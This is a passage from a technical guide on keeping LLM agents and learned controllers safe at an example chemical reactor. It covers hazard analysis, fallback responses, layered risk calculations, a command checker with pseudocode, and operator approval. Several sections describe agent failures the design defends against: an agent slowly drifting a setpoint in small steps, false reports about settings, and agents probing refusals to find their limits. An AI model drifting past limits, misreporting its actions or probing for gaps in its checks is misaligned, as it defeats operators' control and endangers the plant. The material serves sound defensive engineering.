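For LLM agents, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, use STPA to derive rules that software outside the agent enforces. Their example is a calendar agent that moves a meeting because of a medical appointment and reveals the reason to colleagues. No tool malfunctions, and the harm comes from combining one tool that reads events with another that sends email. The rules fall into four groups, which would translate to the reactor like this:

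- Block a setpoint above the limit for the current feed.
- Require a read-back from the PLC after every write.
- Allow changes of up to 1 °C without approval.
- Ask the operator to confirm anything larger.

Doshi and colleagues tested their rules in a formal model, a mathematical description that software can search exhaustively up to a fixed size. The search quickly found ways for private data to leak when the rules were absent, but found none when they were applied. This shows that the rules are sufficient within the model, but the researchers had not yet built the software to enforce them on a working agent. They also write that safety-critical settings may warrant giving agents very little autonomy or excluding them.

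Another difficulty is the labour involved. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) argue that developers could anticipate many seemingly unforeseeable problems with machine-learning products if they analysed hazards beforehand. They propose that language models do part of the STPA work, with people overseeing the critical steps. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool, which is sensible because an LLM can omit hazards as well as invent setpoints. If the same model both lists the reactor's hazards and chooses its setpoints, it may overlook the same hazard in both tasks.

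No published study appears to have applied either method to an LLM agent on a working plant and then counted the hazards the method missed. Both methods are still worth using because they produce specific requirements and cost little compared with an accident. However, a finished worksheet is not evidence that the list of hazards is complete.

### Hold, default, backup, operator or trip

Once the team has its list, it can choose among five responses.

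**Holding the last accepted setpoint** disturbs the plant least. The PID controller keeps adjusting the cooling, and the reactor stays at a temperature that was acceptable a few minutes ago. Holding becomes dangerous when the plant has changed since the setpoint was accepted. Suppose the agent sets 87 °C because the current feed runs best at that temperature, then stops responding. If the next feed decomposes above 82 °C, holding the setpoint heats it past its limit. Holding also preserves drift, because the last accepted setpoint may be the 88 °C that the agent reached in half-degree steps.

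Holding the output of a learned controller that drives the valve is much worse, because the valve then stays in one position regardless of the temperature. If the valve was almost closed for warm-up when the controller failed, the temperature could rise at nearly 2 °C a minute once the reaction started to give off heat.

**Returning to a default**, here the 80 °C stored in the PLC, works even if the last setpoint was wrong. But 80 °C must be safe for whatever is in the vessel, so engineers need to review the default whenever they approve a new feed. If the setpoint drops from 88 to 80 °C in one step, the PID controller opens the cooling valve wide and may chill the reactor well below 80 °C, causing unreacted feed to accumulate. The PLC could instead lower the setpoint by 1 °C a minute and reduce the feed in the meantime.

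**Passing control to a conventional controller** is the natural response when a learned controller drives the valve. Here the agent chooses the setpoint and a PID controller already drives the valve, so the equivalent is to let a script replace the agent, such as the one that lowers the setpoint when the cooling water is warm. The plant keeps some of the benefit of adjusting the setpoint, but the script does not help if it reads the same faulty sensor as the agent.

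**Calling the operator** brings in knowledge that the software lacks, for example that a technician is recalibrating a sensor. It suits only slow problems, because a person needs at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond to a safety alarm, according to industry guidance that Akintoye and Harrow cite.

False alarms limit its value too. CISA advises plants to compare an AI system's false positives with the base rate of true ones. Suppose the agent writes a dangerous setpoint in one review out of 1,000, and a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of the harmless reviews. Over a year of 17,520 reviews, the operator would receive about 16 genuine alarms and 175 false ones. An operator who investigates 11 false alarms for each genuine one is likely to become careless. The software should therefore refuse a single bad command without raising an alarm, and alert the operator when bad commands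 form a pattern.

**Tripping the plant** is the most thoroughly tested response and needs nobody's judgement. It also has hazards of its own.

### Why a shutdown is not always safe

After the reactor trips, the vessel contains cold, partly reacted material. If operators warm it too quickly during restart, the unreacted feed can release heat faster than the cooling can remove it. IEC therefore requires designers to specify how the plant starts up and restarts, and notes that start-up may need additional safety functions. After a trip, the safety system must normally keep the process in the safe state until someone resets it.

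States that are safe individually can create a new hazard when they coincide. IEC asks designers to identify these combinations, such as several vessels venting into one flare system or overloading the emergency storage. AI makes such coincidences more likely. If one agent manages three reactors and misreads their shared batch sheet, all three could trip within minutes and together might need more emergency cooling than is available.

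An industrial furnace can sometimes respond to a failure by turning down its flame instead of tripping immediately. In the Kenexis *Functional Safety Podcast*, Ed Marszal, a consultant who sits on a US committee for the process safety standard, describes heaters in which liquid flows through tubes inside a firebox. If the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst, so a trip cuts the fuel and puts out the flame. Staff then have to purge and relight the firebox, which takes long enough to spoil the product or force the restart of a distillation column. Some companies therefore delay the trip and have the ordinary control system turn the flame down to a minimum. This is possible only because the tubes usually take many minutes or longer to overheat. If the flow resumes, the heater can return to full power without a restart.

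The reactor could have a similar intermediate state, in which the PLC closes the feed valve but keeps stirring and holds the vessel at 80 °C, so that the material already inside finishes reacting under control. This state is useful when the cooling still works but nobody is sure what the agent has done.

A refused command alone should not trip the plant. In Joo and Kim's trials on a real plant, the safety layer refused 41% of the agents' commands. If every refusal tripped the plant, an agent that sent one command per review and had the same refusal rate would cause about 20 shutdowns a day. It is better to trip on the plant's condition, such as a temperature of 100 °C, than on the AI's. The main exception is a learned controller that fails when its backup is unavailable, because then nothing is controlling the valve.

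### A response for each failure

For the reactor, the choices might look like this:

| Failure | Detection | Response | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | No valid reply by the end of the review | Hold, then return to 80 °C after two missed reviews, or before any new feed enters | 60 minutes on the same feed |
| Stale data | Timestamps on the readings | Refuse the command and hold. If the PLC has lost its own temperature reading, stop the feed and open the cooling valve | Under 10 minutes if cooling may have failed, since the reactor would then reach its trip |
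| Impossible value, such as 176 °C | Fixed range of 70 to 88 °C | Refuse and hold | None needed if the check comes before the write |
| Plausible wrong value, such as 84 °C for the 82 °C feed | Comparison with the feed's limit in the plant database | Refuse and hold. If 84 °C is already in force, return to 80 °C | 1 minute, the fastest rise from 80 to 82 °C |
| Repeated refusals | Three in a day | Disconnect the agent, return to 80 °C and call the operator | 30 minutes, until the next review |
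| False report | Comparison with the setpoint in the PLC | Show the operator the PLC's value, and return to 80 °C if a necessary change is missing | Until someone relies on the report or a new feed enters |
| Drift | Limit on cumulative change, plus a score based on plant data | Return to 80 °C, call the operator and start a new session | Two reviews, because the third half-degree step from 82 °C exceeds the 83 °C by-product limit |

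The times come from the reactor's fixed figures, and a real plant would need its own. The thresholds, such as three refusals in a day, are starting guesses. Every automatic response has to work without the agent, so the default and the rules for switching to it belong in the PLC. Responses involve the operator only where the plant is already stable or at least half an hour remains.

A plausible wrong value leaves the least time to respond. A response that begins after the value is written is nearly always too late, so most of the protection has to come from a checker that rejects the command beforehand. How the checker works is a separate subject, but its effect on how often accidents happen is simple to estimate.

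### How often the protection has to work

Every error rate in this calculation is an assumption. The agent makes 48 decisions a day, or 17,520 a year. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, meaning it would eventually damage the vessel if nothing intervened, the protective layers face about 17.5 demands a year.

Suppose three layers stand between the agent and a damaged vessel: the command checker, the automatic trip and a relief valve, which opens mechanically when the pressure gets too high. If each fails one time in 100, independently of the others:

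17.5 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.75 × 10⁻⁵ damaged vessels a year

That is one in about 57,000 years. The plant's target might be 10⁻⁵ a year, or one in 100,000 years, which the design would miss. If the agent instead decides hourly, it makes 8,760 decisions a year and the result is 8.8 × 10⁻⁶ a year, which meets the target.

The improvement occurs only if the error rate per decision stays the same. If the agent errs whenever a particular feed is in the vessel, it will also err in hourly reviews, and the number of dangerous batches will hardly change. Ten wrong setpoints in a row on one feed may also cause only one demand on the trip. Designers should therefore count dangerous episodes as well as dangerous decisions.

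The conventional controller also causes demands. IEC lets designers claim at best one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours for an ordinary control system, or 0.088 a year. Kenexis confirms that this limit is still in the current edition and notes that claiming a better rate means treating the control loop as a safety system. At 0.088 failures a year, the conventional controller with only the trip and the relief valve behind it would damage the vessel 8.8 × 10⁻⁶ times a year, just within the target. The agent causes 200 times as many demands, and any damage from those adds to this figure. With all three layers in place, the total stays below 10⁻⁵ only if the agent makes at most one dangerous decision in about 14,000, a rate that designers would still have to prove.

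### What the standard lets a designer claim

The assumption that the checker fails only one time in 100 is also too generous for ordinary software. In IEC's 2003 edition, a control system that does not conform to the safety standard may be credited with reducing risk by a factor of less than 10. The 2016 edition allows a factor of up to and including 10, according to Marszal. With that limit, the result for half-hourly decisions becomes:

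17.5 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.75 × 10⁻⁴ a year

This is 17.5 times the target. To claim a factor of 100, the plant would have to build the checker to the safety standard. The other two figures also need evidence. A table from AIChE, the American chemical engineers' institute, gives one failure in 100 for relief valves in preliminary calculations, provided the valves are adequately designed, inspected and maintained. The published values it lists range from one in 10 to one in 100,000.

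The 2016 edition also limits how often the ordinary control system can appear in one accident scenario. Marszal explains that the committee chose a limit of two because it considered one too strict. If the agent's setpoint starts the scenario through the control system and the checker runs in that same system, the scenario has reached the limit. If the 90 °C alarm also comes from the control system, it gets no credit. A protective function also gets no credit if it depends on the equipment whose failure caused the problem. Adding a standby processor does not change these results, because Marszal does not accept it as redundancy.

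With a checker credited with cutting demands tenfold, about 1.75 demands a year reach the trip. By convention, engineers use the simple multiplication above only when a safety function faces no more than one demand a year. The way a trip fails explains this limit. Suppose its logic or valves fail unnoticed 0.02 times a year and technicians test it annually. Each failure then goes undetected for six months on average, so the trip is out of action 0.02 × 0.5 = 1% of the time.

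If all 17.5 demands a year reached this trip, multiplying would give 17.5 × 0.01 = 0.175 failures to stop a demand each year. That is impossible if each trip failure leads to at most one accident before somebody discovers it, because the trip fails only 0.02 times a year. At 1.75 demands a year, multiplying gives 0.0175 and a fuller calculation gives about 0.011. Multiplying overestimates the frequency here, but the corrected frequency of vessel damage is still about ten times the target.

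More important for the designer, frequent demands make testing less useful. At 17.5 demands a year, a failed trip faces a real demand after about three weeks, long before the annual test. Safety then depends on how often the trip fails, and IEC has a separate table for such cases that limits dangerous failures per hour. A designer who uses this table is not allowed to use the test interval or the demand rate to justify a lower safety level.

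According to Kenexis's summary, Marszal considers the once-a-year boundary technically wrong because the classification should depend on how often technicians test the function. His objection applies to the example, because with monthly tests the 1.75 demands a year would still be few compared with the 12 tests, and the multiplication would be accurate enough.

### When layers fail together

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. IEC requires designers to assess causes that could disable several layers, or a layer and the control system, at the same time. At the reactor, a sticky deposit could coat the trip's temperature sensor and block the relief valve. A wrong entry in the plant database could make both the agent and the checker misidentify the feed in the vessel.

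Even a small overlap in causes makes this estimate far too low. Suppose 5% of the checker's failures have a cause that also disables the trip, such as a faulty power supply in a shared cabinet. The chance that both fail then rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0006, and the estimate for vessel damage rises from 1.75 × 10⁻⁵ to about 10⁻⁴ a year. Making the checker or the trip more reliable in other respects would barely help, because the shared cause accounts for most of the risk.

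Sharing a sensor between the PLC and the trip is particularly risky. If both rely on one thermometer and it sticks at 79 °C, the PLC reduces the cooling and the trip does not activate, so the same fault creates the demand for the trip and disables it. The IEC forbids this sharing unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable.

A layer can also work correctly and still give no protection. When the agent holds the 82 °C feed at 84 °C, the trip's probability of failure is 1. If all 17.5 dangerous decisions were like this, the estimate would be 1.75 × 10⁻³ a year, or one damaged vessel in about 570 years, assuming the relief valve can handle the gas. Designers therefore need to do a separate calculation for each type of error and include only the layers that can detect it in time.

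Kenexis' *When all you eggs are BPCS and SIS protection layers* points out that the 2016 edition singles out designs in which instrumented layers together have to reduce risk by a factor of 10,000 or more. A checker and a trip that each fail one time in 100 reach exactly that figure. According to the 2003 edition, designers of a single safety function with such a demanding target should consider making the process inherently safer or adding other layers. At the reactor, a mechanical stop could prevent the cooling valve from closing completely. Some water would then keep flowing whatever setpoint the agent wrote, so the reactor would heat up more slowly after a wrong setpoint.

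## Checking every command before it reaches the controller

A command checker is meant to stop plausible but wrong setpoints before they reach the PLC. It is deterministic software, independent of the agent, that accepts or refuses each command.

The Advanced Photon Source, a large X-ray facility near Chicago, lets LLM agents operate some of its instruments. Its staff advise against relying on the agent to respect physical limits. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) recommends enforcing the limits in the firmware, the control library or the tool that the agent calls. It also says that a script, a notebook or a second agent must not be able to reach the same equipment by another path. At the reactor, the agent's account should therefore reach only the checker, and only the checker's account should be able to write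 the setpoint on the agent's behalf.

### One write path

Each command to the reactor goes through seven checks:

| Check | Limit | Example of what it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted setpoint | Reactor temperature only | A command to the stirrer |
| Unit and range | °C, from 75 to 85 | 176, copied from a data sheet in °F |
| Recent human action | No write until the operator releases a manual setpoint | Overwriting the 78 °C that an operator has just entered |
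| Step size | 1 °C | A jump from 80 to 84 °C |
| Hourly change | 2 °C in any 60 minutes | A quick series of small steps |
| Total change | 3 °C from the last setpoint a person approved | Slow drift |
| Waiting time | 10 minutes between changes | Duplicate commands and software loops |

The range is narrower than the 70 to 88 °C that the PLC accepts, and the PLC's range stays in place as a second barrier. In pseudocode, the path looks like this:

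```
receive(name, value, unit, seen):
    lock the write path              # one command at a time
    current = read setpoint from PLC

    require name == "reactor temperature"
    require unit == "°C" and 75 <= value <= 85
    require no operator hold and current == seen
    step = |value - current|
    require step <= 1
    require step + movement in last 60 min <= 2
    require |value - last human-approved setpoint| <= 3
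    require time since last change >= 10 min

    log the command, then write value to PLC
    if setpoint read back from PLC != value:
        block the agent and call the operator
    log the result and unlock

require(condition):
    if the condition is false or cannot be evaluated:
        log the reason, unlock, leave the setpoint alone
        and stop
```

If two copies of the agent run by mistake, the lock stops both from passing the hourly check before either has written anything. Du and colleagues recommend similar guards that mark equipment as busy and reject further commands.

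The value `seen` is the setpoint the agent read before deciding. If an operator has changed the setpoint since then, `seen` no longer matches the current setpoint and the checker refuses the command, even if nobody remembered to set a hold.

Each check states the conditions a command must meet, and the checker refuses the command unless it can confirm them. Some software represents a failed calculation as "not a number", and every ordinary comparison with that value is false. A rule that refuses anything above 85 would therefore let it through, but a rule that requires a value between 75 and 85 would stop it. For the same reason, the checker should refuse a command when data is missing.

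If the connection drops after the checker sends a value but before the PLC confirms it, Du and colleagues advise finding out what happened before sending anything again. For the reactor, this means reading the setpoint from the PLC. A match proves that the PLC holds the right value, but it takes a few more minutes to see whether the reactor can follow it.

The log should cover refused commands as well as accepted ones. Vyas and colleagues would record each proposed command, the plant information the agent had retrieved, the verdict and the outcome. They consider this record non-negotiable for industrial use.

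### Half a degree every half hour

Suppose the agent starts at 80 °C and raises the setpoint by 0.5 °C at every review. Each step is half the permitted size, the hourly change is 1 °C against a limit of 2 °C, and 30 minutes is three times the required wait. Only the total and range limits can stop it:

| Limits in force | Result |
|---|---|
| All | The setpoint reaches 83 °C after 3 hours, and the checker refuses the next increase |
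| All except the total | The setpoint reaches 85 °C after 5 hours and stays there |
| Neither total nor range, including the PLC's own range | The alarm sounds at 90 °C after 10 hours, and the trip acts at 100 °C after 20 |

The total limit stops the drift at the highest temperature that keeps the by-product within its limit. The range limit is still needed, because an operator who approves a further increase without checking it gives the agent another 3 °C.

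The hourly limit should apply to any 60-minute period rather than each clock hour. Otherwise, with a limit of 2 °C an hour, the agent could add 1 °C at 10:40, 10:50 and 11:00, a rise of 3 °C in 20 minutes, without breaking the limit.

The checker could measure the total change by adding up every movement or by taking the distance from the last setpoint a person approved. If it added up movements, the reactor agent would use its whole allowance after three increases of 1 °C and could not bring the temperature back down. Measuring the distance lets the agent return to the approved setpoint. Only a person should be able to reset this starting point, and the checker must store it where a restart cannot erase it. Otherwise, each restart would give a drifting agent another 3 °C.

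The limits also apply to reductions, because a reactor that is too cold accumulates unreacted feed. They do not apply to the PLC's own fallback to 80 °C, which has to work even when the agent has used up its allowance.

### Limits that depend on the plant

The change limits slow a plausible error but may not stop it. With the 82 °C feed in the vessel, the checker rejects a jump from 80 to 84 °C because the step is too large. But every fixed limit would still allow the agent to go to 81 °C at once, 82 °C after 30 minutes and 83 °C after an hour.

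The remedy is to calculate some limits from the current state of the plant:

- **Feed:** the highest permitted setpoint is 85 °C or 1 °C below the feed's own limit, whichever is lower. For the 82 °C feed, this gives 81 °C, which leaves a little room for overshoot.
- **Cooling:** the agent may not raise the temperature while the cooling valve is more than 85% open.
- **Laboratory results:** the agent may not raise the temperature if the last by-product result is more than eight hours old.
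- **Settling:** the agent may not make another change until the temperature is within 0.5 °C of the current setpoint.

The thresholds are illustrative, and engineers would have to derive the real ones for the particular vessel. The checker should read the feed's identity and limit from the plant database, not from the agent. If the database does not respond, the checker must not assume that the feed has no special limit. Similarly, Du and colleagues note that in fault diagnosis, an empty error log does not show that a system is healthy if the software collecting the errors has stopped.

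These rules cannot easily predict how several parts of the plant will interact after a change, so the command is simulated first.

### Propose, validate, retry, fall back

Vyas and colleagues set out the whole procedure as a loop for plants recovering from a fault. It begins with the prompt:

p = Φ(x, f, R(K, x, f), h)

Here *x* is the state of the plant, *f* is the detected fault and *K* is a structured store of plant knowledge, such as which valve serves which vessel. *R* retrieves the relevant part of that knowledge, *h* holds the reasons for any earlier refusals, and Φ assembles everything into the prompt *p*. The language model π then generates an action *a*:

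a ~ π(· | p)

The symbol ~ means that the action is a random draw from the model's probabilities. Finally, a validator *V* outside the model gives a verdict *z*, using a model of the plant *M*:

z = V(x, a, K, M)

The software carries out the action only if the verdict is "accept". Otherwise, it adds the reason to *h* and prompts the model again. When the retries run out, control passes to a fallback that engineers designed beforehand.

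The validator can be symbolic or simulation-based. A symbolic validator checks the proposal against stored facts and rules, such as whether the named valve exists and whether the plant may move from its current operating mode to the proposed one. The seven checks on the reactor's write path are symbolic. They are fast and always give the same answer for the same input, but they do not calculate how the plant will respond.

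A simulation-based validator copies the plant's current state into a simulator, often called a digital twin, and calculates what would happen if the proposed command were applied. Suppose deposits have coated the reactor's cooling jacket, so the valve is 95% open just to hold 80 °C. The agent proposes lowering the target to 79 °C to gain some margin. The new target is in range and the step is small, but the simulation shows the valve opening fully and the temperature settling at 79.6 °C. The reactor would never reach its target and would have no spare cooling for the next disturbance. Reducing the feed would be better because the reactor would generate less heat, but this agent has no authority over the feed, so the validator should refuse the command and call the operator.

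A simulation needs definite acceptance criteria. Vyas and colleagues suggest measuring how long the plant spends in an unsafe condition and how soon it reaches a safe one, then checking whether it stays there and whether any valve or pump reaches its limit. They would also compare the real plant with the prediction during slow changes.

Simulations take longer than rule checks, so there is time for fewer retries, and each refusal has to give the model enough detail to correct its command. A message such as "cooling valve fully open for 12 minutes, limit 2 minutes" identifies the problem and its size, unlike a bare "refused". Vyas and colleagues also propose limiting retries by how often the same type of failure recurs, not just by their total number. If the agent has exceeded the cooling capacity twice, a third attempt is unlikely to be worth the time.

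### Two simulated plants

*From Detection to Action* tested this loop on two simulated plants with two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini. The researchers ran each fault ten times with each model. The monitoring software identified each fault for the agents, so the tests did not cover diagnosis.

The first plant was a mixing module with four tanks, a main pump and a bypass pump. The agents had to choose the next operating mode and switch on the right equipment. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in every run without a retry. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in every run with a failed pump, a clogged line or a leak, but in only 5 of 10 with a worn pump and 6 of 10 with a faulty sensor. Its reported total is 51 successes in 60 runs, but the five listed faults account for only 41 successes in 50 runs. The other ten may have been fault-free runs.

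Neither model ever failed to switch on equipment it needed, but with the worn pump, GPT-4o-mini kept switching on the main pump as well, although the chosen operating mode excluded it. A checker for this kind of task therefore has to look for extra actions as well as missing ones.

The second plant was a stirred reactor with heat-releasing reactions, more like the example reactor. Ordinary PID controllers ran the temperature, liquid level and inlet flow, and the agent could propose new setpoints for all three, with up to five retries.

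| Fault in the simulated reactor | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits reduce heat transfer | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Outlet pump loses capacity | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Total | 28 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

A run counted as a failure if it had to use the fallback, even if the plant kept operating. The success rates therefore measure how often the agent was useful, but give little information about the plant's safety.

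Retries helped when the model could use the feedback. With the stuck cooling valve, GPT-4.1-mini needed about two retries on average and always found acceptable setpoints, while GPT-4o-mini never recovered when its first proposal failed. In the mixing module, retries fixed 44% of GPT-4o-mini's rejected runs with the worn pump and 33% with the faulty sensor. Allowing more retries would probably have produced more of the same errors.

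A single call for an action took 2 to 3 seconds, but a whole run, including simulation and retries, averaged 33 to 41 seconds in the mixing module and 43 to 52 seconds in the reactor. That is fast enough for an agent that reviews a setpoint every half hour but slow for an emergency, since the example reactor would warm by about 1.7 °C in 52 seconds without cooling. A learned controller that moves a valve in every scan needs a filter that runs continuously instead.

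These results show that the loop can work, but the conditions were favourable. The simulated reactor served both as the plant and as the model that checked the proposals, so the model's predictions matched the plant exactly. The researchers acknowledge that a real deployment would have to allow for sensor noise and an inaccurate model. Stronger language models might do better, though, since both of those tested were small ones chosen for cost and speed.

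The earlier study *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* used a similar loop to control two small laboratory heaters, one cooled by a fan. A decision took 12 seconds on average with simulated heaters and 34 seconds with real ones. The real heaters kept changing temperature while the model was processing, so the readings no longer matched the expected values, which led to more retries. The checker should therefore repeat its checks with fresh readings immediately before writing to the controller.

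That study also shows why the language model should not do the simulation itself. In one example, a heater warmed by about half a degree in 30 seconds, but the model's forecast was more than 3 degrees too high by the end. When the retries ran out, the software applied the best action available instead of a fallback. This may be acceptable for a desktop heater, but at a reactor it would make the check only advisory.

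### Operator approval as a check

A person can notice problems that nobody wrote into a rule or a simulator. The best-documented design for having a person check commands comes from particle accelerators. Osprey, a software framework from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, connects language-model agents to control systems. Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc describe its use at the Advanced Light Source, an X-ray facility that serves more than 40 experimental stations, in *Osprey* (2025).

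Osprey's agent wrote a complete plan before it did anything. Operators could approve, edit or reject individual steps, and every step that controlled the machine needed explicit approval. The software paused and saved its state while it waited for an answer.

In the published demonstration, a user asked the agent to move a set of adjustable magnets through their range and back, and to measure the effect on the beam's size. The agent found the control channels, retrieved three days of data, wrote the script and ran it. Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues (2025) report in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* that preparation took a few minutes instead of several hours. The measurements took about an hour. A mistake could have caused the loss of the beam, which stops dozens of experiments for at least half an hour.

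Hellert, Martino and colleagues report in *Status of Osprey* that seven US accelerator facilities had deployed the framework by 2026. They write that software first screens the agent's code for risky patterns, then an operator reviews the action, and finally the system compares it with a list of permitted channels and their limits. Osprey's *Architecture Overview* gives a different order for single writes, with a master switch first, then the limits, then the operator.

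Checking the limits before the operator reviews a command means they never have to consider a value that the system would refuse. Checking them after the review catches any mistake the operator makes while editing, and any change in the plant during the wait. The reactor can do both because the checks take almost no time. Du and colleagues similarly recommend tying each approval to one target and one change, then checking it again before execution. An approval of 81 °C at 09:00 must not authorise 81 °C at 15:00, when a different feed may be in the vessel.

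Two details in Osprey's documentation need care if a plant copies the design. One approval setting lets the language model decide whether to ask the operator, so the check depends on the model it is supposed to check. The limits step also applies to single writes but not to scripts that the agent generates, so engineers must confirm that another layer enforces the same limits on scripts.

The documentation's example of an approval request contains only a channel name and a new value. This is enough when the operator has just asked for that change. It is too little when an agent proposes a change by itself. For the slow drift at the reactor, the screen at 09:30 might show:

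```
TEMPERATURE SETPOINT    83.0 °C -> 83.5 °C
Why approval is needed  3 °C total limit reached
Since last review       06:00, 80.0 °C; six increases
Feed limit              86 °C (plant database)
Last by-product result  0.9%, sample taken 04:30
Simulated peak          83.9 °C, cooling valve 71% open
If nobody answers       stays at 83.0 °C; expires 09:40
```

The third line shows the drift, which a request for half a degree would not reveal on its own. The fifth shows that the reassuring laboratory result predates all six increases. All these values come from the plant, the checker or the simulator. The agent's own explanation can appear below them, labelled as unverified.

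### Approval without scrutiny

There seems to be little direct evidence of how carefully operators examine an agent's commands. The published accounts of Osprey do not report how many actions operators approved, edited or rejected, or how long operators took to do so. The accounts show that an approval step is practical in a working control room, but not that it catches errors.

A high approval rate is hard to interpret by itself. If operators accept 99 of 100 proposals, the agent may be very good or the operators may have stopped reading them. Plants can tell the difference by occasionally inserting a proposal that is known to be wrong, with the write path blocked so that approval has no effect. If operators approve 6 of 20 such proposals, the estimated miss rate is 30%, but with so few tests the true rate could be from about 12% to 54%. Even a 12% miss rate would make approval a weak layer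 of protection.

The number of requests is easier to control. Requiring approval at every review produces up to 48 requests a day. If the checker allows small changes and requires approval only when the agent reaches the 3 °C total, an agent that stays near 80 °C may not need approval for days. Each request then indicates something unusual. However, nobody reviews the smaller changes beforehand, so the feed limit and the other automatic checks have to be sound.

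Rejections are also useful information. The code in Osprey's *Human Approval* can pass the operator's reason back to the agent, but if the operator gives none, it sends only "User declined". At the reactor, operators could pick from a short list of reasons, such as "wrong feed", "sensor under repair" and "too soon", with one click, which would give engineers something to analyse.

### Where the checker can fail

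**The simulator can be wrong.** Suppose it assumes that the cooling jacket can remove 100 kilowatts, but deposits have reduced this to 80. If the reaction releases 78 kilowatts at 83 °C, the simulation shows 22 kilowatts to spare when the reactor has only 2. One precaution is to repeat the simulation with less favourable assumptions. A second run with 75 kilowatts of cooling would show a 3-kilowatt shortfall, so the setpoint would be rejected. Another precaution is to compare each prediction with what then happens and stop accepting setpoint increases when the two diverge.

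Neither precaution helps if the simulator omits the hazard. A model without the decomposition reaction would show the 82 °C feed running normally at 84 °C, even with pessimistic cooling figures. *From Detection to Action* acknowledges that a digital twin can test actions only against faults that somebody has modelled. The simulation should therefore supplement the feed limit and never override it.

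**The agent and the checker can share a faulty sensor.** If the reactor's thermometer reads 4 °C too low, the vessel is at 84 °C when every screen shows 80 °C. The agent detects nothing unusual, the checker accepts a setpoint of 80 °C, and the simulator starts from the wrong temperature. The fixed limits still restrict the setpoint, but they allow the vessel to run 4 °C hotter than intended.

A second thermometer solves much of this if the checker refuses all changes when the two differ by more than 1 °C. The cooling water offers another comparison. The heat it removes is its flow multiplied by its heat capacity and its rise in temperature. With a flow of 2 kilograms a second and a rise of 5 °C, this is:

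2 × 4.18 × 5 ≈ 42 kilowatts

If the reaction is expected to release only 35 kilowatts at 80 °C, the vessel may be hotter than the thermometer indicates. The calculation cannot show which instrument is wrong, but it justifies refusing an increase and calling a technician.

**Retries can find a gap in the limits.** Suppose the agent has misidentified the feed, so all its proposals are unsafe, and the checker would miss 5% of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* gets through is:

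1 − 0.95ⁿ

This is 5% for one attempt, 14% for three and 26% for six, the most that a budget of five retries allows. Real attempts are not independent. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* found that most retries repeated a path the model had already tried, despite an instruction in the prompt not to. A deterministic checker refuses an identical proposal every time, so repeats waste time but are harmless, and the danger comes from proposals that vary.

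Informative refusals also lead the agent towards the limit. An agent that learns it was 2 °C above the limit will probably propose the limit itself next, and the agents on the Korean test plant discovered their limits from refusals in this way. Every value within the limits, including the limits themselves, therefore has to be acceptable, and any safety margin has to be built into them.

Two retries per review would be a reasonable start for the reactor. If the plant also disconnects the agent after three refusals in a day, a review in which all three attempts fail will disconnect it and call the operator. The agent should not retry after a refusal for recent human action or for the total limit, because neither situation calls for a better proposal.

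**Limits can be so tight that staff disable them.** If the cooling water warms every afternoon and the best setpoint moves by 4 °C, the 3 °C limit on total change would interrupt the operators every day for a harmless change. Somebody would probably eventually widen the limit to 10 °C or switch the check off. There appear to be no published figures on how often this happens with AI agents.

Before installation, engineers can test whether the checker refuses sound commands by running a year of the operators' own setpoint changes through it. If it refuses, say, 60 of 500 sound changes, they should examine those 60 and either adjust the limits or add a rule for the situation. Temporary exceptions should expire at the end of the shift, and permanent changes should go through the plant's normal procedure for modifying control software.

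The way the checker switches off matters most. If staff can bypass it and leave the agent connected, the agent can change the setpoint without any check. Osprey's master switch instead blocks all writes. At the reactor, disabling the checker should likewise cut the agent's only path to the PLC, which then returns to its stored setpoint of 80 °C.

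## Keeping a learned controller within safe limits

Proposing, simulating and retrying a command took most of a minute in published tests. That is fast enough for an agent that reviews a setpoint every half hour, but a learned controller driving the reactor's cooling valve might act every five seconds. The protection must work at that speed, and it must also depend on the state of the plant, because the right valve position changes during a batch.

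Engineers can switch control of the valve from the learned controller to a simpler one while the simpler one can still return the plant to a safe state. Or they can leave the learned controller in charge and correct only the actions that would push the plant past a safe limit.

### A simple backup for a complex controller

The Simplex architecture pairs a high-performance but unverifiable controller with a simple, verifiable backup. A decision module monitors the plant and switches to the backup before the plant reaches a state from which the backup can't recover it. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces the design to the practical need to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while it runs. The title of a report by Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing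 Systems*, indicates that industrial plants were an early concern.

Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), the best-known statement of the principle, illustrates it with a sorting program. A fast routine that may contain bugs sorts a list, and a simple check tests the result. If the result is wrong or late, a slow routine that engineers have proved correct sorts the list instead. The final list is therefore correct even if the fast routine fails. A reactor is harder to protect because the controller cannot undo the heating caused by a badly timed valve movement, so the system has to switch to the proven controller before harm occurs.

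Sha also questioned the common belief that several different versions of a program make a system robust. A small calculation shows why. Suppose the chance that a program fails during some period is:

P = 1 − e^(−0.1 × C/E)

Here *C* is the program's complexity and *E* is the effort spent developing it. Both equal 1 for a complex program that gets the whole budget.

| How the team spends the budget | Chance that the system fails |
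|---|---|
| One complex program | 9.5% |
| Three complex programs with a third of the budget each, and a majority vote | 16.7% |
| Half on the complex program, half on a backup a tenth as complex | 0.4% |

The last figure is optimistic because it assumes the programs fail independently and the switch always works. But most of the gain comes from the backup being simple enough to get right.

The backup should still differ from the main controller. *GURU* (2026), which applies Simplex to engineering software, reports that in nuclear plants' experience with digital controls, the main common-cause concern is software faults shared by every identical copy.

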